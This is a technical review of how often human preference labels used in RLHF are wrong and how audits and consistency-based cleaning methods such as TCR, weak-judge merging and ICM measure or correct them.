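A count of cycles can't show how many human labels are wrong, so researchers audit labels by comparing them with another judgement. Their estimates of the share of wrong labels in a dataset range from a few percent to nearly half. Much of the difference comes from whether they compared the labels with a second labeller, a group of reward models or a classifier trained on the same labels. None of these reliably gives the true preference, so the audits measure disagreement, only part of which is labelling error.

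### How often two people agree

In early RLHF studies, two people comparing the same pair of responses usually agreed 60–75% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported about 73% agreement among their labellers. Bai and colleagues (2022), who collected Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, reported about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) notes that comparisons vary less from person to person than ratings do, but still vary a lot.

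If every pair had a right answer and labellers made independent errors at a rate of $e$, two labels would agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$. Agreement of 75% would then imply an error rate of 15%, and agreement of 60% would imply 28%. These figures are too high if people disagree because of near-ties or differences in taste, and too low if labellers share a bias.

### Eight reward models against HH-RLHF

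HH-RLHF contains about 160,000 training pairs, some labelled for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) scored the pairs with eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, and counted for each pair how many models gave the higher score to the response the labeller had chosen.

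| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On about 26% of the pairs, therefore, at least five of the eight models disagreed with the label. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the pairs again, 40 from each row of the table, and explain their answers. They could also answer that both responses were good or that both were bad.

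The study identified six sources of unreliability. The table below gives each source's share of three sets: labels that all eight models and most annotators rejected, pairs that most annotators called "both bad", and pairs from groups where the annotators often disagreed.

| Source | Rejected by all models and most annotators | Both responses bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
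| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

One clear mistake involved a user who liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The labeller chose a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. In a typical subjective question, a user asks for travel advice, and one response recommends shopping while the other recommends a zoo. Labellers apply different criteria when some prefer a direct answer and others prefer a follow-up question. They have different thresholds when they see the same flaws but disagree about how serious those flaws are. In the last two rows, neither response is acceptable, but the original labellers had to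 pick one.

Only the first row consists of labels that a developer should clearly reverse. If 64% of all the labels that the eight models rejected were mistakes, those mistakes would make up 4.6% of the dataset. The true figure for that group is probably lower, because the 64% leaves out labels that the annotators upheld. However, some of the labels that one or more models supported are probably also mistakes.

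A label can be right even when all eight models disagree with it. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and each model is wrong on 25% of pairs. If all these errors were independent, fewer than one in a thousand of the labels that all eight models rejected would be right. But suppose that on 30% of pairs the models all give the same answer for the same reason, still wrong a quarter of the time, and that their errors are independent on the rest. About half of the labels they all reject would then be right. Reward models often learn from the same datasets, so shared errors are likely.

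The annotators provide separate evidence. When all eight reward models preferred the response that the original labeller had rejected, the annotators mostly did too, though this comparison covers only 40 pairs. Yeh and colleagues then reversed every label that no model agreed with, removed the harmless pairs whose labels only one to three models agreed with, and trained a language model on the result. GPT-4o judged its responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original labels for 77 of 100 prompts. The cleaning probably helped, but GPT-4o may share some of the reward models' preferences.

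A majority of people isn't proof either, since the majority may share a bias and the minority may simply have different tastes.

### Why 38.97% is not an error rate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give a much higher estimate for HH-RLHF, with 38.97% of labels noisy. They used Cleanlab, a program that trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest and flags those to which the classifier gives a low probability. They didn't compare the labels with trusted answers or new human judgements.

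The method is a poor fit for preference labels because Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from one response at a time. They count 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that they split each pair into one response labelled good and one labelled bad. But an HH-RLHF label records only which response is better, so both responses in a pair may be excellent or both may be poor.

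A classifier that sees only one response from each pair can flag many labels even when they are all correct. Suppose that each pair contains two responses of random quality and that labellers always choose the better one. A response at the 30th percentile will be chosen 30% of the time, so the classifier should predict "rejected" and will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all percentiles, even an ideal classifier disagrees with 25% of the labels. Cleanlab's rule is more cautious than flagging every disagreement, but a real classifier is also less accurate than an ideal one.

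The share of HH-RLHF items that Cleanlab flagged may mainly reflect how hard it is to predict a comparison from one of its two responses. The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of the items in SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, which is close to the 50% we would expect from a classifier that had learned nothing. It flagged only 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which all contain grades for individual responses.

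### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. The raters scored the harmfulness of single prompts and saw no responses, so these judgements are not preference labels. The ratings come from the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people recruited through the online platform Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% of the set from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

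To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random, then split the raters at the median of this ratio. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a high rating gets a low ratio, while someone who separates mild prompts from serious ones within each theme gets a higher one. The measure doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt, so it can't separate such careful distinctions from carelessness.

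Simulated panels of five raters then decided by majority whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters disagreed with panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half disagreed on 11. The reported 18.6% matches the sum of these counts, 28 out of 150, so the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters appears to be 11.3%. Some of that effect probably comes from borderline prompts, where almost any change of raters can tip the majority.

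The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although the abstract describes it as the shift caused by filtering. If the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent raters raises the mean by about half the gap. The gap suggests that correcting labels by giving consistent raters more weight would change the average rating as well as reduce noise.

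The same paper has more direct evidence of people contradicting themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, the same person's scores for two nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, 17% of pairs of ratings for reworded prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, then rated a rewording of it at 0.

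When one prompt was clearly more harmful than another, raters scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 8% of 392 comparisons. This is the study's closest equivalent to a reversed preference label. The test used only four pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by screening labellers on these traits.

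### Errors that labellers share

Slips and changes of mind can produce contradictory labels, but errors don't contradict each other when they come from one shared criterion. To find those errors, researchers usually measure how often people choose responses with a particular feature, or alter the feature and see how people's judgements change.

The evidence that people prefer longer responses is weaker than the evidence that models do. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites findings that reward models and AI judges favour longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected averaged 940. Most pairs in that data had responses of similar length, so the small average difference doesn't rule out a strong preference when the lengths differ a lot. Preferences also depend on who is choosing.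 *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three sets of human labels and found that the preferred traits were mostly similar, but that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, didn't share the other two groups' preference for polite responses.

There is stronger evidence that a confident tone misleads people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously, and hid the instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the results. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another looked for errors. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

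The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They found more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because crowdworkers in a similar experiment gave the lower rating to a response written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although better responses may sound more assertive. The study's main weakness is that the researchers who supplied the trusted answers knew what they were testing.

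People also tend to prefer responses that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices from these comparisons. With the other features held equal, none changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

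In a second experiment, one response in each pair was correct. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and showed five crowdworkers a response that corrected it and a persuasive one that agreed with it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up and didn't hold the user's view, so their mistakes came from failing to recognize the sound argument.

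More recent work suggests that much of the preference for agreement is harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. When two responses differed in how agreeable they were, labellers preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has labellers from five countries.

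Agreeing with the user is an error only when the user is wrong. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
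| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement nearly disappears for invalid moral claims, but in Chatbot Arena it is strongest for those claims, perhaps because voters are often judging replies to their own claims. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't hold other features constant, so people may have preferred agreeable responses partly because they were better in other ways.

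Majority voting magnifies these effects, which look small in individual labels. Suppose two responses are equally good and each labeller has a 56% chance of choosing the one that agrees with the user. A majority of five labellers will choose it 61% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 89% of the time. Adding labellers averages out random errors, but it also makes a shared bias look like a clear preference.

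### Are people's preferences ever truly cyclic?

Transitivity is a useful constraint only if people's real preferences seldom form cycles. *Intransitivity of Preferences*, published by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, contains the best-known evidence that they can. Tversky offered people choices between gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. When two gambles were close, many people ignored the small difference in odds and took the larger prize. When the gambles were far apart, they took the better odds, and their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected the eight participants from eighteen volunteers because they seemed prone to this pattern, so his results don't show how common it is.

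Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies. They argued that people can produce such results without ever holding a cyclic preference, if their ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Nobody's ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A at once, so under this explanation

$$P(A \text{ over } B)+P(B \text{ over } C)+P(C \text{ over } A)\le 2.$$

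If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 65% of the time each, their most frequent choices form a cycle. Changing rankings can explain this, because the three proportions add up to 1.95 and a mix of transitive rankings can produce a total of up to 2. At 90% each, the total would be 2.7, which changing rankings can't explain. Many of the studies that Regenwetter and colleagues examined were consistent with transitive but changing preferences. Testing this requires repeated choices from the same person, so a single cycle in a preference dataset can't show whether the labeller made a mistake, changed their mind or has a cyclic preference.

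There is much less evidence about people comparing language model responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs a cyclic dataset from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model. For example, one pair might be labelled by honesty ratings and the next by helpfulness ratings, so that the labels form a cycle. This dataset is useful for testing whether a model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how often people's preferences form them.

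Theoretical work often assumes that each individual's preferences contain no cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that each labeller ranks all the responses, so any cycle must come from combining their rankings. Without a count of real cycles in individual judgements, developers have no measured value for setting the weight of a transitivity constraint. They would have to estimate one from repeated labels in their own data.

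### Most datasets can't contain a cycle

The way developers collect preferences often rules out cycles before anyone looks for them. The table gives the usual format of six datasets.

| Dataset | What the labeller does | Pairs compared per prompt | Can the labels form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Chooses one of two responses | 1 | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes between two responses | 1 | No |
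| Community Alignment | Chooses the best of four | 3 | No |
| PRISM | Scores up to four responses | Up to 6 | No |
| InstructGPT | Ranks four to nine responses | 6 to 36 | No |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | Compares two summaries at a time | About 6 on average | Yes |

Labellers for the Community Alignment dataset chose the best of four responses to each prompt, which only shows that it beats the other three. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned each choice into three pairs. The same response wins all three, so no error can produce a contradiction. If labellers had compared every pair of the four responses, that would have been enough to locate some errors.

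Scores and rankings cover every pair but don't show contradictions in a labeller's preferences. A labeller who ranks four responses together has to resolve any conflict before recording an answer. If the labeller misreads the best response and puts it last, three of the six pairwise labels are wrong, but all six are consistent with one another. A developer who treated them as independent comparisons would take that consistency as evidence of accuracy and would miss that one misreading caused all three errors.

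Chatbot Arena has many votes on the same models, so the votes can form cycles between models. But each vote usually concerns a different prompt and different responses, so all the votes in a cycle may be right. For example, model A could beat B on a coding question, B could beat C on a poem and C could beat A on a medical question.

Labeller identities are needed to estimate reliability and to separate differences of taste from errors. The public version of HH-RLHF doesn't include them. PRISM and at least one public release of Chatbot Arena votes do, but an identity is of limited use if the person never judges the same responses twice. OpenAI's summary comparisons are the most suitable of the six because they record who gave each label and include several comparisons of summaries of the same text.

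For most other datasets, a developer would have to collect new labels to use consistency constraints. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answers. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If people changed their answers 10% of the time, 500 repeats would measure that rate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option, which would prevent some arbitrary choices. To check for cycles as well, the developer would need at least three responses to some prompts and would have to show them to labellers two at a time.

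## Experiments that use consistency to clean labels

Most human preference datasets can't contain cycles, so researchers have tested consistency-based cleaning mainly on AI judges, which can compare every pair of responses cheaply. Removing contradictory labels usually improved results by a point or two. There is little sign of a similar benefit for human labels, and even for AI judges, only a small part of the error shows up as cycles.

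### Dropping the labels that contradict a ranking

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues clean an AI judge's labels during reinforcement learning. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge compares every pair, and the cleaned labels become rewards. No separate reward model is involved. The method, topological consensus rewards (TCR), has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. A tie gets no arrow.
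2. Put the responses in order with a greedy algorithm. A response that no remaining response beats goes to the front, and one that beats no remaining response goes to the back. If there is neither, the response with the most wins minus losses goes next in line at the front.
3. Drop every arrow that points from a later response to an earlier one.
4. Reward each response with its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows, then standardise the rewards within the group.

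In the four-response example used earlier, every label fits the order A, B, C, D except "D beats A". The responses' scores, measured as wins minus losses, are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so a reward based on win rates can't separate A from B or C from D. Dropping "D beats A" changes the scores to 2, 1, −1 and −2 and recovers the full order. The greedy algorithm can miss this solution because A and B start with the same score. If it puts B first, it drops two labels, both of which may be correct.

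When the labels contain no cycle, the algorithm drops nothing. If there are also no ties, the standardised rewards are identical to those from win rates, so TCR makes a difference only on prompts where the judge contradicts itself.

### Why wrong labels lie in more cycles

The case for dropping these labels rests on how many cycles a wrong label creates. Suppose two responses are $d$ places apart in the true order of $n$ responses, and every label has an independent error rate of $e$. A third response ranked between them completes a cycle with a wrong label if both of its own labels are right, which has probability $(1-e)^2$. It completes a cycle with a correct label only if both of its own labels are wrong, which has probability $e^2$. A third response outside the two completes a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$ in either case. The expected numbers of cyclic triples are therefore

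$$\text{wrong label: } (d-1)(1-e)^2+(n-d-1)\,e(1-e),$$

$$\text{correct label: } (d-1)\,e^2+(n-d-1)\,e(1-e).$$

Liu and colleagues simplify this by comparing a wrong label that spans almost the whole order with an upper bound for a correct label. The ratio is then about $p/(1-p)$, where $p=1-e$ is the probability that a label is correct. This is about 4 when 20% of labels are wrong and 9 when 10% are.

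They add that the advantage holds at every distance, but the full expressions are equal when $d=1$, so a wrong label between neighbouring responses appears in no more cyclic triples, on average, than a correct one. Across all pairs, an average of one third of the other responses rank between the two being compared. At an error rate of 20%, a wrong label therefore appears in 2.7 times as many cyclic triples as a correct one, which is still a useful signal but a weaker one than the simplified ratio would make it.

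Liu and colleagues tested the argument by simulating groups of 8 to 12 responses with label error rates from 10% to 30%, running 1,000 trials for each of 25 combinations of group size and error rate. Of the labels that the greedy algorithm dropped, 85.2% were wrong, compared with 20.1% of all labels. The share of dropped labels that were wrong rose from 76.3% with 8 responses to 91.6% with 12.

These simulations favour the method because their errors are independent by design and their groups are larger than those in the paper's training tests of group size, which used four to seven responses. With four responses and an error rate of 20%, an exact calculation shows that only 52% of the labels in the smallest set that breaks all cycles are wrong, if ties between equally small sets are broken at random. Removing these labels would catch only 19% of the wrong ones. The 85.2% is the share of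 dropped labels that were wrong, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong labels the algorithm found.

### Fewer cycles than the error rate predicts

Liu and colleagues also measured how often real AI judges give contradictory labels. They used RewardBench 2, a test set in which each prompt has one preferred response and three rejected ones. GPT-5.2's labels formed a cycle on 5.0% of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2's did on 8.2%. Qwen3-32B, the judge they used for training, produced cycles on 6.7% of prompts and picked the preferred response in 85.7% of comparisons.

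Those last two figures don't fit together if errors are independent. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it takes only a short calculation. A set of labels without a cycle spells out some order of the responses, so we can add up the probabilities of all the orders:

$$P(\text{no cycle})=(1-e)^{n(n-1)/2}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(1+r+\dots+r^{\,j-1}\big), \qquad r=\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

If errors were independent, an error rate of 14.3% would produce a cycle in about 34% of prompts with four responses, five times the judge's rate of 6.7%. An error rate of 2.3% would match the judge's rate.

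One explanation is that the judge's mistakes are consistent with one another. Suppose a judge ranked all four responses without contradiction but put the preferred one second on 43% of prompts. It would have the same accuracy and no cycles. A stable bias toward long or confident answers could cause this.

Reversing two neighbours in a ranking doesn't create a cycle, so near-ties could also be a cause, but they can't be the only one. The accuracy figure covers only pairs that include the preferred response, while cycles can also form among the three rejected ones. If the judge had chosen at random in each pair of rejected responses, those three alone would have formed a cycle on 25% of prompts. The judge must have ranked them fairly consistently or called many of those pairs ties.

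Ties lower the cycle rate, but probably not by enough. About 8% of comparisons were ties on average. If they were spread at random, they would reduce the expected number of cyclic triples by 22%. Ties may also affect the accuracy figure. Liu and colleagues say it excludes them, but their pseudocode counts a tie as a wrong answer. If every tie was counted as an error, the error rate on the remaining labels would be about 7%, and 18% of prompts should still contain a cycle.

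So most of this judge's errors are probably consistent with a stable ranking, and searching for contradictions can't find them. This also makes the cycle rate a poor guide to accuracy. When Liu and colleagues told the judge to declare a tie unless it was certain, the cycle rate fell to 2.3%, but measured accuracy also fell, to 76.8%.

Liu and colleagues found the same mismatch between consistency and agreement with people in *Aligning with Logic*. They had language models compare summaries for coherence, with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V2's agreement with human judgements from 72.7% to 74.9%, but the share of five-summary samples without a cycle in its preferences fell from 93.1% to 79.4%. Mistral-7B had one of the best transitivity scores, 95.1%, but it agreed with people on only 63.6% of pairs and gave the same answer on only 59.9% when the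 order of the summaries changed.

### Training on the cleaned labels

In its main training experiment, *Voting with the Graph* fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. It ran each method five times and tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging the responses. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation across runs.

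| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rate, without cleaning | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Drop random labels from cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse random labels in cycles | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR outperforms win rates by 1.3 points. With five runs each, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.2 to 2.8, so this comparison alone doesn't establish an improvement. The 0.4-point difference between TCR and HodgeRank, which fits scores by least squares, could easily be due to chance.

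The HodgeRank result also shows how large the noise may be. When there are no ties, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so standardising them gives exactly the same rewards as win rates. The two methods can therefore differ only in how they handle ties, yet their results are 0.9 points apart. TCR's own result varied by a similar amount, from 52.9 in the main comparison to 51.8 in a test of different judge prompts that appears to use the same set-up.

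That second test nevertheless gives the best evidence that TCR helps. With four different prompts for the judge, TCR beat win rates by 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. The average gap is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.3 if the runs were independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. TCR also scored 0.6 points higher with a smaller model and a different training algorithm. TCR therefore seems to give a small benefit over uncleaned labels, at least as GPT-4.1 judges it. However, GPT-4.1 may share some of the training judge's biases, so cleaning could raise the score by making those biases more coherent.

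The size of the benefit is harder to explain. If the judge produced cycles on the training prompts as rarely as on RewardBench 2, TCR would change the rewards for about 7% of prompts with four responses. It would change rewards more often in larger groups, since under the formula above, the same implied error rate of 2.3% would produce cycles on 38% of prompts with eight responses.

Encouraging the judge to declare ties may give some of the same benefit without analysing cycles. Win rates scored 50.6 with the main experiment's prompt and 51.6 with a cautious prompt that encouraged ties. TCR scored 51.8 with the main experiment's prompt. Encouraging ties therefore helped about as much as cleaning the labels, though this difference too is within the spread between runs.

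In another comparison, TCR scored 52.5 with Qwen3-8B, against 50.0 for training with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 40 million preference pairs. Cleaning accounts for only 0.6 points of this gap, because using the AI judge's win rates without cleaning scored 51.9 with the same model.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the table that dropping a contradictory label is safer than reversing it. But their method reverses a randomly chosen label from the cycle. In a cycle of three with an error rate of 14%, each label has a 38% chance of being wrong, so a random reversal usually adds an error. Even so, reversal scored only 0.6 points lower than no cleaning, a difference that could be due to chance.

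The experiment doesn't test informed correction, which would reverse a label only when the evidence against it is strong. In the four-response example, reversing "D beats A" would be right 72% of the time at this error rate. That figure assumes independent errors, but the judge's low cycle rate suggests they aren't independent.

### Merging several weak judges

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines judges' preferences before removing cycles. For each prompt, the method adds up the judges' preferences on every pair, so that an arrow's weight shows how strongly the group favours one response over the other. It then uses the same greedy algorithm as TCR to find a low-weight set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Finally, it ranks each response by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

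Cycle rates from studies with different numbers of responses per prompt are not directly comparable, because more responses create more chances for a contradiction. This study used ten responses per prompt, and GPT-4o's labels contained a cycle for 64% of prompts in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 38% in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. By the formula for independent errors, these rates correspond to error rates of 2.8% and 1.3%. With four responses per prompt, the same judge would produce cycles on about 8% and 4% of prompts, similar to the rates in *Voting with the Graph*.

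Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true preferences with high probability if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that each judge reverses each true preference independently with a probability below one half. For ten responses with a complete true order and an error rate of 20%, the bound on the probability of failure is

$$90\,e^{-0.045N},$$

where $N$ is the number of judges and $e$ is the mathematical constant. It takes 167 judges to bring this below 5%. With the three judges in the experiments, the bound is far above 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof also provides little support for removing cycles, because once the majority is right on every pair, there are no cycles left to remove. Judges that share errors would weaken the result further.

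The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question, and three smaller models judged them. The table shows the average score of the selected responses across five benchmarks.

| How the response was selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B's direct answer, with no selection | 51.3 |
| Most votes in pairwise comparisons | 53.7 |
| Merged preferences, cycles left in | 54.9 |
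| Merged preferences, cycles removed | 56.1 |

Removing cycles improved the score on all five benchmarks, by 1.2 points on average. With single judges, it raised the average score by 0.9 to 2.0 points. The largest gain was on HumanEval with Qwen2-72B as its own judge. The score rose from 61.0% to 68.9%, which is 13 more of the 164 problems solved.

Four of the five benchmarks have answers that a program or an answer key can check, so these gains don't depend on ratings from another model and are better evidence of error correction than the Arena-Hard scores. But the paper's main results table doesn't show the spread between runs, and choosing one good response is easier than correcting every label.

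Hu and colleagues also used their method to select training data. A model wrote eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and they trained two other models on the top-ranked responses. A reward model then scored the trained models' responses to HH-RLHF prompts. For Llama-2-7B, the average score was 67.2 with their method and 66.1 with a random choice of response. Choosing the longest response gave 66.7, about half of the gain, as it did for Mistral-7B. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a preference for longer responses in the judges, the reward model or both, which removing cycles can't correct.

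### Repairing the strength of preferences

The judges' scores in that study carry more information than a choice between two responses, which can make errors easier to locate. *CURATRON* (2024) addresses incomplete and corrupted preference data and draws on robust principal component analysis, a technique for separating a simple underlying matrix from a small number of large errors.

The idea suits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are the difference between their scores, $r(i)-r(j)$. A matrix of these log-odds for every pair therefore has rank at most two, however many responses it covers. A corrupted entry breaks this pattern, and the other entries show what it should have been.

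For example, suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and someone has changed the A–D entry from 3 to −3. The route through B gives $1+2=3$, and the route through C gives $2+1=3$. If only one entry is corrupted, it must be the A–D entry, and its correct value must be 3. With plain labels and a 20% error rate, the same contradiction left a 65% chance that "D beats A" was wrong.

This precision depends on knowing the strength of each preference, which usually takes many labels per pair. One label gives only a 1 or a −1, and a matrix of these labels isn't low-rank even when they are all correct. A perfect ranking of four responses, for example, gives a matrix of rank four, the highest possible. The approach therefore suits comparisons between a few models with thousands of votes better than it suits an ordinary preference dataset.

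### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen and colleagues don't correct existing labels at all. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) generates new ones, using the score described earlier, which rewards predictability and penalises contradictions. It looks for the set of labels $D$ that maximises

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labelled examples}\big)-I(D).$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim such as "response A is better than response B", $y_i$ is its label (true or false), and $I(D)$ counts contradictions. The parameter $\alpha$, which starts at 50, balances the two terms.

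The search begins with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, ICM picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by an amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $\exp(-\Delta/T)$. $T$ shrinks during the search, so ICM is more likely to accept a worse set of labels early on, which helps it escape local optima. It can also return to an example and change its label.

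Without the repair step, the penalty would be too small to remove many contradictions. The sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so removing one contradiction raises $U$ by 2. With $\alpha=50$, a 4% fall in the probability of a single label would cancel that gain.

For preferences, the only constraint is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. ICM doesn't check transitivity. The constraint mainly prevents ICM from giving every claim the same label, which would be easy to predict but carry no information. Without the constraint, ICM almost always did this on preference data. Wen and colleagues consider predictability the more important of the two terms.

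ICM was tested on Alpaca, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Llama 3 70B learned from about 2,000 pairs, and the test used 933 pairs whose correct label was the majority view of four people.

| Source of the training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
| One human label per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o, majority of 10 answers | 65.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 53.0% |

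ICM beat the human labels by 2.5 points. This gap is larger than the spread between runs, but with a test set of this size, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. A single human label per pair is also fairly noisy supervision.

The last row is the most direct test of what consistency can do alone. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, searches a language model's activations for a direction that gives a claim and its negation opposite truth values. It uses no labels and no measure of predictability. It scored 53.0%, close to guessing, even though Wen and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and either direction. On mathematics problems it reached 67.0%, against 77.0% for ICM. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the many features other than truth that also satisfy simple consistency rules. For preference pairs, length is an obvious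 candidate, since "A is longer than B" and "B is longer than A" also have opposite truth values.

In larger experiments, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs. They changed the method to handle long examples. The new version divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, relabels the part left out and repeats. When two labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is more confident about and changes the other.

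The resulting reward model was less accurate on the RewardBench test than one trained on 5,000 production-quality human labels. On two difficult subsets, one about chat and one about mathematics, the human-supervised model reached 66%, while most of the others were near chance. But using ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs worked better than training on 512 human labels, so it may be useful where expert labels are scarce.

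The difference between the two reward models was less visible after reinforcement learning. The assistant trained with the ICM reward model matched the average score of the one trained with the human-supervised reward model. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave these scores, so they may partly reflect preferences that the two Claude models share.

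ICM works only for concepts that the pretrained model has already learned. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because this rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. ICM would also lose a preference peculiar to one group of labellers, for the same reason.

It is also unclear whether ICM could clean an existing set of human labels. When the search started with every example labelled, either at random or with the model's own first guesses, it often got stuck in a poor solution. Starting from thousands of noisy human labels might cause the same problem, although they would be right more often than random ones.

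### Little evidence from human labels

Of the cleaning methods tested above, none started from human preference labels.

| Study | Labels the method cleaned or produced | How the study measured success |
|---|---|---|
| *Voting with the Graph* | Labels from one AI judge | AI judges |
| Hu and colleagues | Labels from several AI judges | Mostly answers that can be checked |
| Wen and colleagues | Labels generated by the trained model | Human labels and a reward model |
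| *Aligning with Logic* | Human labels, with 10% reversed on purpose | Human labels |

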